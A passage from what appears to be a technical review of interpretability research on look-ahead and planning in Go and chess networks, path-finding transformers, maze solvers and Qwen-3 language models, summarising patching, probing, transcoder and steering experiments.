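Leela Zero is an open-source Go engine. Its largest network is convolutional, with 40 blocks of layers and 47 million parameters. Like Leela's chess network, it learned to predict the results of searches.

In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture a group with every move, and the defender extends the group in a zigzag across the board. The attacker captures the group when it runs out of space at the edge, but the group escapes if one of the defender's stones already lies in the ladder's path. So whether to continue the ladder depends on what will happen many moves later.

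A researcher who studied Leela Zero in 2023 made 50 pairs of positions, with and without a stone blocking a ladder. The network typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without the blocking stone and 3.4% with it. The researcher then copied activations from the blocked position into the unblocked one. Copying only channel 118 in the first five blocks of the network produced 79.9% of the difference in log probability, enough to lower the move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel produced 15.7% of the difference.

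The network's judgement of the ladder therefore depends heavily on one channel, but this channel doesn't seem to represent a sequence of moves. Its activations stayed nearly the same after the researcher moved a stone to remove the ladder, so it may simply detect a stone in a certain direction. Information can travel only two points per block, and channel 118 shows the difference almost as soon as information about the blocking stone can arrive. This leaves little time to work through the ladder move by move. The network also judged shorter and longer starting ladders much less well, which suggests a learned pattern more than a general procedure.

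Ladders can run in four directions, and the network has a similar channel for each. Some late layers also worked against the final judgement by making the ladder move less likely, even when nothing blocked the ladder. Late layers have a much larger effect of this kind in chess.

### Correct moves that disappear

Sandmann and colleagues applied the logit lens to a given layer of the Leela chess network by setting the outputs of all later attention and MLP parts to zero, then passing the activations at all 64 squares to the network's normal output stage. They kept the later layers' rescaling because Leela, unlike most language models, rescales its residual stream after every addition.

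This readout needs no extra training. Some other versions of the lens are trained to reproduce the final output from earlier layers, which would tend to hide the disagreements that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to find.

Intermediate layers favour reasonable chess moves. In a tournament, playing the moves read out after layer 5 gave an Elo rating of 993, compared with 1082 after layer 10 and 1670 after layer 13. The full network, which ends with layer 14, was rated 2268.

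The full network solved 88.6% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. In many of the puzzles it failed, an earlier layer had ranked the correct moves first. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". To collect more, they applied the filters from the original look-ahead experiments, but kept positions in which the correct first move ranked first after some intermediate layer but not at the end. They also required the network to find the rest of the solution when given the first move.

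This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved and that passed the same filters. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles and ends in checkmate in 45.6%. In 68.3%, the network chose a quiet move instead.

Leela has a second output that estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing. In the forgotten puzzles, its average estimated chance of winning was 21.6% in the starting position but 75.6% after the correct first move. In 97% of these puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. The network can therefore detect most of these wins after the correct first move.

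### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

An intermediate layer might rank the right move first by luck or through a simple heuristic, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test, it was larger than 95% of the effects from patching random squares. Probes identified the third move's landing square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

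They also cut the connection through which head L12H12 carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In one forgotten mate in two, this lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

A stricter test is whether the correct move needs look-ahead to reach first place. In 2,068 of the puzzles with signs of look-ahead, the correct move still led just before the last layer. Cutting the L12H12 connection removed its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, while cutting the head's strongest other connection did so in 5.8%. Cutting the matching connection in head L13H3 as well raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for the strongest other connections in both heads.

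These results show that look-ahead still operates in most of the forgotten puzzles and that some of the lost solutions depend on it. But even with both connections cut, the correct move kept its lead in more than half of the cases. Sandmann and colleagues point out that the information could take other routes. A heuristic that favours checks and captures could also rank many of these moves first, so it's unclear how many of the 8,648 solutions come from look-ahead.

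### Steering against safe play

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution survived until after the last layer's attention part, so it was the final MLP that overturned it. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe moves. To measure this preference, they used concepts from an old version of Stockfish, whose programmers had written formulas for things like king safety and threats. For each concept $c$, they calculated

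$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ after layer $\ell$, and $\Delta c_m$ is how much the move improves $c$ for the player.

Suppose a quiet move improves the player's safety by 20 points and a sacrifice reduces it by 30. If one layer gives these moves probabilities of 60% and 40%, its safety preference is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 30 = 0. If a later layer changes the probabilities to 80% and 20%, the preference rises to 10.

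In 10,000 positions from games between computers, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and put less weight on attacking. The researchers then found the direction in the activations that most increases the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and steered against it after layer 13.

This raised the solve rate on the general puzzles from 88.6% to 92.5%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding the few that the researchers had used to choose the setting.

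Puzzles usually reward aggressive play, so anything that makes the network more aggressive might help. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, check or sacrifice. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than restore lost answers.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their safety concepts simply represent certain types of move. Concepts that separated these types well tended to recover more puzzles (correlation 0.45), but three of the four safety concepts recovered clearly more than this correlation predicts. Steering towards attacks on the opponent's king as early as layer 2 also recovered many puzzles, and about three-quarters of the improvement appeared only in the last layer. This suggests steering mainly weakens the override. A preference for safety is therefore a likely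 cause of the override, although the researchers haven't identified the weights that produce this preference.

### What the training target would have been

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether Leela's training had rewarded the quiet moves. They ran the search that sets the network's training target on every forgotten puzzle, with the original settings. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. The network's choice of quiet moves was therefore an error by the standard of its own training.

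In 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, the probabilities just before the last layer were closer to this target than the final ones. Selection explains part of this, because the researchers kept only puzzles in which the final output was wrong. In the solved puzzles, the earlier probabilities were closer in just 7.3% of cases, and the last layer raised the correct move's median probability from 47% to 80%. The last layer also adds about 600 Elo points in the tournament. It seems to favor types of moves that help in most positions but fail in the forgotten puzzles.

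When the full engine uses the network with its normal search, it corrects most of these errors. With a limit of 8 positions per search, it found the correct first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This rose to 92.0% with 128 positions and 99.1% with 2,048.

### Other Leela networks

Sandmann and colleagues applied the layer-by-layer readout to six Leela networks, with widths of 256, 512 or 768 and either 10 or 15 layers. Four came from different stages of Leela's development. The other two appear to be the main network and the version that Jenner and colleagues had adapted to ignore earlier positions. In all six, some solutions to the 10,000 general puzzles appeared in earlier layers and then vanished.

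This is all they tested in the four additional networks. They didn't patch squares, cut attention connections, train probes for future moves or steer, so the comparison doesn't show that the look-ahead circuit recurs.

A solution that appears in an early layer and vanishes in a later one doesn't imply that the network looked ahead. A network that uses only heuristics might rank a queen sacrifice first in an early layer because it captures a pawn with check, then rank it lower in a later layer because it loses the queen. If the sacrifice was the solution, that position would also count as a forgotten puzzle.

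Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied BT4, another Leela transformer. They approximated its attention and MLP parts with large sets of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and traced how these features affect each candidate move. In one example position, they report the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described, plus more of its steps. They don't measure how often it occurs, so this is only preliminary evidence that look-ahead recurs in a second Leela network.

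They have broader evidence that BT4 evaluates different moves separately. The 100 most influential features for each of its two most likely moves overlapped by only 7% on average, and by 1.6% in positions where the network strongly favoured one move. This is consistent with Cruz's finding that the earlier network keeps two lines of play mostly separate.

BT4 also sometimes gives too much weight to defence. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8%. When Lin and colleagues removed White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. Suppressing the feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect. They conclude that the pawn made the network's assessment too defensive. This resembles the override in forgotten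 puzzles, but the evidence comes from a single position, and a mate in one doesn't require looking at later moves.

The same position shows how redundancy can hide a mechanism. The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and features in three different layers carry this information. Cutting the link from d3 to h7 in all three layers lowered the mating move's probability only from 28.8% to 23.4%. Pushing the features strongly in the opposite direction lowered it to 0.7%, though this does more than remove the information.

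### The same circuit with less influence

If researchers find a counterpart to L12H12 in a much larger chess network, they would also need to measure how often it decides the move. Suppose that a sacrifice starts at even odds and look-ahead adds 2 to its log odds in both a small network and a large one, while a preference for safety subtracts 1 in the small network and 3 in the large one. The sacrifice then has a probability of 73% in the small network (log odds of +1) and 27% in the large one (log odds of −1). Patching would show the same look-ahead effect in both, but only the small network would favour the sacrifice.

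These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that safety preferences grow with size. But Yin and Steinhardt found something similar in language models. Larger models still had induction heads, but those heads contributed less to learning from examples. The forgotten puzzles also show that a wrong move is poor evidence that a network lacks look-ahead. To compare chess networks of different sizes, researchers could cut the look-ahead connections in each one and count how often its chosen move changes. They would need to do this in ordinary positions as well as puzzles.

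## Path-finding in transformers trained on trees, graphs and mazes

Path-finding is easier to study than chess because textbook algorithms solve it exactly, which gives researchers something to compare a network's computation with. Nobody can write down a short procedure that always finds the best chess move. Researchers can also lengthen the path, add branches or add layers one at a time. The network receives a list of edges (connections between nodes) and has to get from a start node to a goal node. To choose even the first step correctly, it usually needs information about the graph several steps ahead.

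### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, taught a transformer to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The transformer has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. The input lists the edges, then the goal, then the root where the path starts. The goal is always a leaf, a node with no children. After training on 150,000 trees, the transformer wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

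Suppose a small tree has the edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5, 4→6 and 4→7, with root 1 and goal 7. The network works up from the goal, which involves no choices because each node has only one parent. Going down from the root would mean choosing between branches.

1. In layer 1, the head copies the first node of every edge into the position of the second, so the position for 7 now contains "4→7". It also copies the goal to the final position, where the network will predict the next node.
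2. In layer 2, the head at the final position attends to the edge that ends in 7 and copies its other end, 4.
3. In layer 3, the head attends to the edge that ends in 4 and copies 2.
4. In layer 4, the head attends to the edge that ends in 2 and copies 1, the current node. The route is complete, and the next step is 2.

Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. They work like induction heads in reverse, copying the token before a match instead of the one after it. Five layers of them can move up five edges of the tree.

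To test this account, the researchers replaced each head's output with the same head's output on a different tree. If layer 3 contributes only the node two edges above the goal, its output from any other tree with the same node in that position should work equally well. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. This test is stricter than ordinary patching because it checks what an activation represents as well as whether it affects the network's output.

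For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time, using positions whose original content is no longer needed, such as the commas between edges. Suppose the tree continues 7→10→12→15 and the goal is 15, six edges below the root. By layer 4, the final position has climbed from 15 to 7. If a spare position started at 7, it has climbed to 1, and the last two layers can join the two parts of the path.

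The spare positions come before the goal in the input, and this kind of transformer passes information only from earlier positions to later ones. The network therefore starts these extra climbs without information about the goal, mostly from nodes it has learned to favour at each position. Replacing the contents of the spare positions had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect on paths of five, and a clear effect on longer ones.

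The last two layers also use a heuristic that raises the scores of the current node's non-leaf children, which helps when the climbs don't reach far enough. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, so the details may differ for other orders.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) used directed graphs with no cycles. A node in these graphs can have several parents, so working backward also involves choices. The network has to name the next node on a path from the start to the goal. The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps needed to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

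Most random graphs need a lookahead of only one or two, and a network trained on them did badly on graphs that needed five. The researchers therefore built training graphs that evenly covered lookaheads up to 20 and ruled out obvious shortcuts. A six-layer network of width 16 trained on these graphs learned to solve graphs of up to 41 nodes almost perfectly.

To find its algorithm, they changed each attention weight to see which ones affected the answer. They then altered the input to see what information those weights depended on, and linked the results from the first layer to the last. They found that the network works on every node at once. For each node $v$, the activations store a set $R_\ell(v)$ of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges two sets:

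$$R_{\ell+1}(v) = R_\ell(v) \cup R_\ell(u)$$

Here $u$ is a node at the edge of $v$'s current set. In a chain from 1 to 9, node 1's set extends to 2 after the first layer and to 3 after the second. Node 3's set also extends to 5 after the second layer, so the third layer merges the two sets and extends node 1's set to 5. By then node 5's set extends to 9, so the fourth layer completes the chain. The distance each set covers doubles with every layer after the first.

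This algorithm explained almost all of the inputs that Saparov and colleagues examined, and it didn't appear in an untrained network. However, their method discards attention that doesn't fit the expected pattern, so it could miss heuristics working alongside the algorithm. The network also often merged smaller sets than was possible. A network trained on lookaheads up to 12 solved lookaheads of 13 and 14 but none longer, although six layers of perfect doubling would reach 32.

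### How far one pass can reach

Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a transformer with $k \geq 3$ layers can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead. The table compares this with climbing one edge per layer and with perfect doubling.

| Layers | One edge per layer | Ma and Sojoudi's construction | Perfect doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 32 |
| 8 | 7 | 33 | 128 |
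| 12 | 11 | 513 | 2,048 |

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Ma and Sojoudi's proof that training can succeed covers only a two-layer network that writes out each step of its search, including backtracking from dead ends. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proved that even a one-layer network can learn to find paths in trees by writing out the steps.

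Very shallow networks do hit a depth limit in practice. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) predicted that a three-layer transformer could always chain three facts, could chain four only if they came in a suitable order, and would fail at five. A trained network scored 100% on three facts, 46.1% on four and 25.1% on five. But a dozen layers of doubling would be enough for every problem in this section, and much deeper models still fail at short distances, so their main difficulty seems to be learning the algorithm.

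### Larger graphs and larger models

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks with 14 random seeds for each graph size. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero. When the researchers fixed the graphs at 31 nodes and varied the networks' width, wider networks reached an early plateau sooner, but width had no clear relation to how much training they needed to get past it. Training networks to write out the search didn't solve the problem either. On graphs of up to 35 nodes, larger networks learned to do this from fewer examples but used more computation overall.

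In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested far larger models on star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a central node. The model has to name the first node on the branch that ends at the goal, without writing out any reasoning. They trained each model on one branch length at a time and gave it feedback only on the final answer, except for GPT-5.4, which they could only prompt with examples.

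| Model | Longest branch solved above chance |
|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch, 1.6 million parameters | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 3 steps |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 5 steps |
| GPT-4o | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

Qwen 3 has 20,000 times as many parameters as the smallest model but managed only two more steps. Larger models handled additional branches much better than longer ones. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't help, which fills a gap in Saparov and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, so current models may manage more steps.

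The models were limited mainly in what they could learn during training. None learned to solve six-step branches when trained on them directly, but the best models trained on shorter branches could solve branches of up to eight steps. Saparov and colleagues' training data mixed short and long searches, so their network could learn a short search first and then extend it. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) likewise found that a one-layer transformer learned a general algorithm when its training graphs contained only distances it could handle.

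The training objective matters too. In ordinary next-token training, the network sees the correct path so far, so it can predict every node after the first by following the only available edge. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that networks trained this way stayed at 50% accuracy on two-branch stars, no better than guessing, even with more data or parameters. Training the network to predict two tokens at a time raised accuracy to 100%. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports nearly 100% accuracy on star graphs of every shape tested for networks trained to predict their own next internal state.

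Huang and colleagues found that in a two-layer network, the first layer attends to the goal and the second retrieves the node before it. They found the same attention pattern in a standard eight-layer transformer on star graphs with five branches. This is good evidence that working backward from the goal recurs in a deeper network, but it is limited because matching attention patterns don't show that the rest of the computation matches.

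Xu and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning because it usually lets a model write out intermediate steps, which makes it hard to isolate planning within a single pass. Studies of large reasoning models have the same problem. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro planned almost optimally in Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, and in a disguised graph version of it. However, they often reasoned in writing, and the researchers had no access to their activations. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* found that language models playing four-in-a-row searched less deeply in their written reasoning than people do. Search depth explained none of the differences in performance that remained after accounting for search breadth.

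### Maps inside maze-solving transformers

A maze is also a graph, with squares as nodes and openings as edges. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained transformers on mazes written as lists of connections. In a 12-layer network with 9.6 million parameters, linear probes could reconstruct most of the maze from the activations at a single token, just before the path begins, and worked best after layer 2. A six-layer network with 1.2 million parameters had no clear representation of the maze, but it had trained only on mazes without forks, so its size may not be the reason. Some other networks also solved mazes well, although linear probes could not recover a map from their activations.

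In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) compared two networks of about 19 million parameters that had the same width and depth but different numbers of attention heads and different position encodings. In both, heads in the first layer gathered information about the two ends of each connection in the maze at the semicolon that follows it. One network then represented each connection with a single feature, while the other combined a feature specific to that connection with one shared by all connections.

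Turning on the feature for a missing connection could make either network plan a route through it, though this worked in only 35% of cases in the network with the two-part code. Removing connections worked less well in both. The two networks therefore store the same information in different formats. Neither maze study traced how the networks use the map to choose a route.

### Recurrent networks on larger mazes

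A recurrent network can avoid the depth limit by running for longer. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested two existing maze solvers, DT-Net and PI-Net, each with 0.78 million parameters and trained only on 9×9 mazes. When run for 3,000 rounds, DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99×99. PI-Net became less accurate above 59×59.

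DT-Net seems to use dead-end filling, which repeatedly blocks any square with only one open neighbour, apart from the start and goal. In a maze without loops, only the route remains. A loop has no dead ends, so the method leaves it in place. DT-Net's output matched this algorithm's in 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, including many with loops, where both gave the same wrong answer. Running DT-Net for longer didn't help with loops.

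But the match failed after a seemingly minor change to the start position. The training mazes always started at a dead end. When the start had several open neighbours, DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would still have solved them. Training new networks on a few mazes with loops made them much more accurate overall but worse at solving larger mazes, and Knutson and colleagues couldn't identify their algorithm. A network can therefore follow an algorithm closely on one kind of maze without having learned it in general.

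### One algorithm or several

The path-finding networks share an early step more clearly than a full algorithm. In the first layer, the network from Brinkmann and colleagues and both networks from Spies and colleagues gather the two ends of each edge in one position. Ma and Sojoudi's hand-built construction starts in much the same way. Previous-token heads in language models do the same kind of copying, so this step isn't specific to planning.

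Networks also commonly work backward from the goal, but the task may explain why. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out that a star graph has no junctions in the backward direction, and the same is true of a tree. A better test would use graphs that branch more backward than forward. If networks worked forward on those graphs, their usual direction would reflect the shape of the graph rather than a general tendency to work backward.

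Brinkmann and colleagues' network joins partial routes in its last layers, which resembles the merging that Saparov and colleagues found throughout theirs. But Brinkmann's network mostly extends its routes by one edge per layer, while Saparov's can double them. The two recurrent networks differ more, although both spread information between neighbouring squares: the Sokoban agent extends routes from both ends, whereas DT-Net removes everything that isn't on the route.

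The evidence that language models with billions of parameters work backward is only indirect. When Xu and colleagues tested their fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes further along the correct branch. A model that climbed from the goal and stopped too early would make this kind of mistake, for example by answering 4 instead of 2 in the tree above. Such mistakes made up a smaller share of the errors in more capable models. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn several strategies at once, but the researchers examined attention only in the small transformer.

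## Planning one word ahead in language models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

To write "an accountant", a language model must choose "an" before it has written the noun, so the choice between "a" and "an" is a very small test of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used this test and several like it in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* to compare five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Because the models belong to one family, size is a more plausible explanation for any differences between them.

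### Why reading a future word is not enough

As with the board games, a probe that predicts words a model hasn't written yet doesn't prove that the model plans. Suppose a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe that reads the current number could predict many later ones, although the model only has to add two each time. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that a probe may predict the future from facts about the present situation, even if the model hasn't worked out any consequences.

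Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduces a new animal. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in almost every layer. They then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model tested, the story switched to the new animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change at all. The probe's success was clearly a poor guide to how much the activations affected the choice of animal, though they may have played some part, since the model could still get information from earlier words in the prompt.

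Hanna and Ameisen therefore require causal evidence. They say that a model engages in latent planning, meaning planning that it doesn't write out, if it has a representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write that word or concept later than the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits it.

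For example, after reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital, so the representation probably doesn't affect that word, and there is no backward planning.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar two-part definition, and *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also relies on causal tests.

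### From "financial records" to "an"

To find these representations, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network that researchers train to imitate one of the model's MLPs. It converts the MLP's input $h$ into a long list of features $z$, then uses them to reconstruct the MLP's output:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

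The Qwen-3 transcoders have 163,840 features per layer, most of which are zero on any given input. Ideally, each feature responds to a single concept, whereas an MLP unit may respond to several. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words whose scores it raises.

A feature circuit shows how these features affect one another on a single input. Researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders, add back whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct, and hold the attention weights fixed. They can then calculate exactly how much each feature directly adds to every later one. The calculation leaves out any effect a feature has by changing which words the attention heads attend to.

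One prompt reads "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". The first sentence shows the model what kind of answer to give. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the circuit works roughly like this:

1. At the final "is", features for accountants and accounting are active, although neither word appears in the prompt.
2. These activate features that raise the scores of words beginning with "acc".
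3. Both groups activate features that raise the score of "an", which the model then writes.

Hanna and Ameisen call the features in the first two steps "planning features". These features seem to represent the word in any context, not only when the model is planning to write it.

### Results by size

The full test has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen measured recall separately for each article, meaning the share of that article's cases the model gets right. Every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a".

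In a second task, the model completes text such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". It has to choose "is" or "are" before it writes the number.

| Parameters | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" | Planning features active when "an" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Zero, always "a" | Very low | Few |
| 4 billion | Intermediate | Just below chance | Many in successes, far fewer in failures |
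| 8 billion | Intermediate, higher | Perfect | Many in successes, far fewer in failures |
| 14 billion | Above 0.8 | Perfect | Many in both |

The size at which a model succeeds therefore depends on the task, even within one model family. The 8-billion-parameter model always chose the right verb but often chose the wrong article.

When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, every model gave the right number. The small models usually gave it even after the wrong verb, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". This shows that they can do the subtraction, so the questions weren't too hard for them. They may have failed because they did the subtraction only after choosing the verb.

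The recall scores in the table reflect instruction training as well as model size. Hanna and Ameisen repeated both tasks with the base models, the versions before instruction training. From 1.7 billion parameters up, the base models had higher recall of "an" than the instruction-trained models of the same size, but lower recall of "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the article task resembles ordinary text, while instruction training puts more emphasis on arithmetic.

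### Switching the planning features off and on

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the planning features affect the article. To identify these features consistently, they selected those that were active at the last word of the prompt and either raised the score of the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated them most.

They then set these features to zero in the examples that each model got right. This lowered the probability of the correct article only where it was "an". In the examples that the model got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, which greatly increased the probability of "an" where it was correct and had almost no effect where "a" was correct. Without information about the next word, a model can write "a" by default, so it needs the plan mainly when the correct article is "an".

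The choice of examples could have produced some of this pattern, since almost any disruption might make right answers worse and wrong answers better. As a control, Hanna and Ameisen changed the same number of randomly chosen active features. Setting these features to zero occasionally made answers worse, but multiplying them by five didn't improve answers.

Multiplying the planning features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. A feature at zero stays at zero when multiplied by five, so at least some planning features must have been active in the examples these models got wrong. The connection from the planned noun to the article therefore exists in these models, but too few planning features are active for it to work reliably. Hanna and Ameisen didn't test whether weaker connections also contribute to the failures. They matched features by meaning, so the results are better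 evidence that the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models share an algorithm than that they share an implementation.

### Direct and indirect effects

An "accountant" feature might also raise the score of "an" directly, because the two words often appear together. This effect, combined with a general tendency to write some article, could produce the right choice without the circuit's third step. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all other features fixed, so that only direct effects remained.

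Suppose a model is choosing between "a" and "an", and the log odds of "an" are −0.5, a probability of 38%. The "accountant" feature adds 0.1 to the log odds directly and 0.4 through later features, for a total of 0.5. Multiplying the feature by five adds four times that total, or 2.0, which raises the probability to 82%. If the later features are held fixed, the same multiplication adds only 0.4, which raises the probability to 48%.

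These numbers are invented, but the real results followed a similar pattern. With the other features fixed, setting the planning features to zero did much less harm, and multiplying them by five hurt as often as it helped. Much of the planning features' effect therefore passes through the features that raise the score of "an".

In another test, Hanna and Ameisen added the planning features to unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the planned word, but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence that the features don't simply promote an article, and it also means the backward step depends on a context that already calls for one.

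### Is "an accountant" one memorized unit?

Even if all of this is correct, it may not be planning. The model may have memorized "an accountant" as a single item that takes more than one token to write, like a long word. Choosing "an" would then be the start of writing that item, not preparation for a separate word.

Hanna and Ameisen reply that "is 1 dog left" is unlikely to be a memorized unit, yet changing the features for the number 1 affects the choice of "is" in much the same way. The reply is convincing for that task, but the models could use a different mechanism to choose articles.

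*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) provides better evidence about articles. Kim and Lee studied Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In each model's word vectors, they found one direction that separates words starting with a vowel sound from those starting with a consonant sound. They fitted this direction only to words with regular spelling, but it also correctly classified at least 95% of exceptions such as "hour" and "university".

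They then invented words by generating random vectors that resembled those of real words, and varied only each vector's component along this direction. The models had to translate a Chinese sentence containing the invented word into English. As the vector moved from the consonant side to the vowel side, the preferred article changed from "a" to "an". The models had never seen these words with any article, so they must have learned a general rule.

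To test whether models anticipate the next word in ordinary text, Kim and Lee trained a linear map from the activations just before the article to those just after it. In late layers, the top five words decoded through the map included the real next word about 90% of the time. They then translated the vowel direction back through the map and steered with it, which at best reversed 84–90% of article choices, and 86.1% in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

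The steering result is less clear than the result with invented words. A state that is about to produce "an" usually comes before a word that starts with a vowel, so the map could learn to associate the two. Steering might then partly change the article's score instead of the anticipated noun. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they haven't identified the exact computation.

Kim and Lee's results also don't conflict with the failures of the smallest Qwen-3 models, because their study kept only passages in which the model predicted both the article and the next word correctly. The results show how models from 1 to 70 billion parameters can choose the article when they succeed, but not how often they succeed at each size.

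### Smaller models that also plan

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report planning in all 23 models they tested, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used questions that suggest a particular noun, such as "eye" or "heart". They steered each model at a single position near the end of an "eye" question, using the difference between its average activations on "heart" and "eye" questions. The model then answered "heart" more often and used "a" more and "an" less.

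The findings disagree partly because they rest on different measures. Maar and colleagues looked for any shift in the expected direction, whereas a high recall requires the model to choose correctly without help. They also found weaker planning in smaller models, which suggests that planning increases gradually with size. The multiplied features in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model are consistent with this. But steering near the end of a question may change what the model takes the question to be about, which would be less specific than changing a feature for the answer.

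Maar and colleagues also tested the choice between "is" and "are" in Gemma3 27B. When they steered from an answer of 3 towards 1, the model wrote "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. Simply adding "is" to the prompt never made it write "1", so the steering must have changed more than the verb. Steering from 1 towards 3 changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number to 3. This second result looks more like a change to the grammar than to a planned answer.

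### Spanish and Chinese

In Spanish, the article depends on the noun's gender. After a description of a marine animal with eight tentacles, for instance, the model has to write "el" because the next word should be "pulpo" (octopus). Recall of "la", the less common article in the test, improved with model size but never exceeded 0.6. Changing the planning features had little effect, mainly because few were active. Those that Hanna and Ameisen found responded to the English word, which has no gender. The researchers suggest that the Qwen-3 models may not be good enough at Spanish.

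The results were better in Chinese, which requires a measure word between a number and a noun, as in "four *head* of cattle". The right measure word depends on the noun. Using ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the planning features for one noun with those for another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and at most 52.2% in the larger ones. Direct effects alone were about half as large, so these circuits rely less on intermediate features than the English ones do.

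Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn planning separately for each task instead of acquiring one general mechanism. The same models showed little backward planning when they wrote rhyming couplets.

### An earlier measure of preparation

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, had asked the broader question of whether models compute some information at one word only because it will be useful at later words, which they call pre-caching. The alternative, which they call breadcrumbs, is that whatever helps with the next word also happens to help with later ones.

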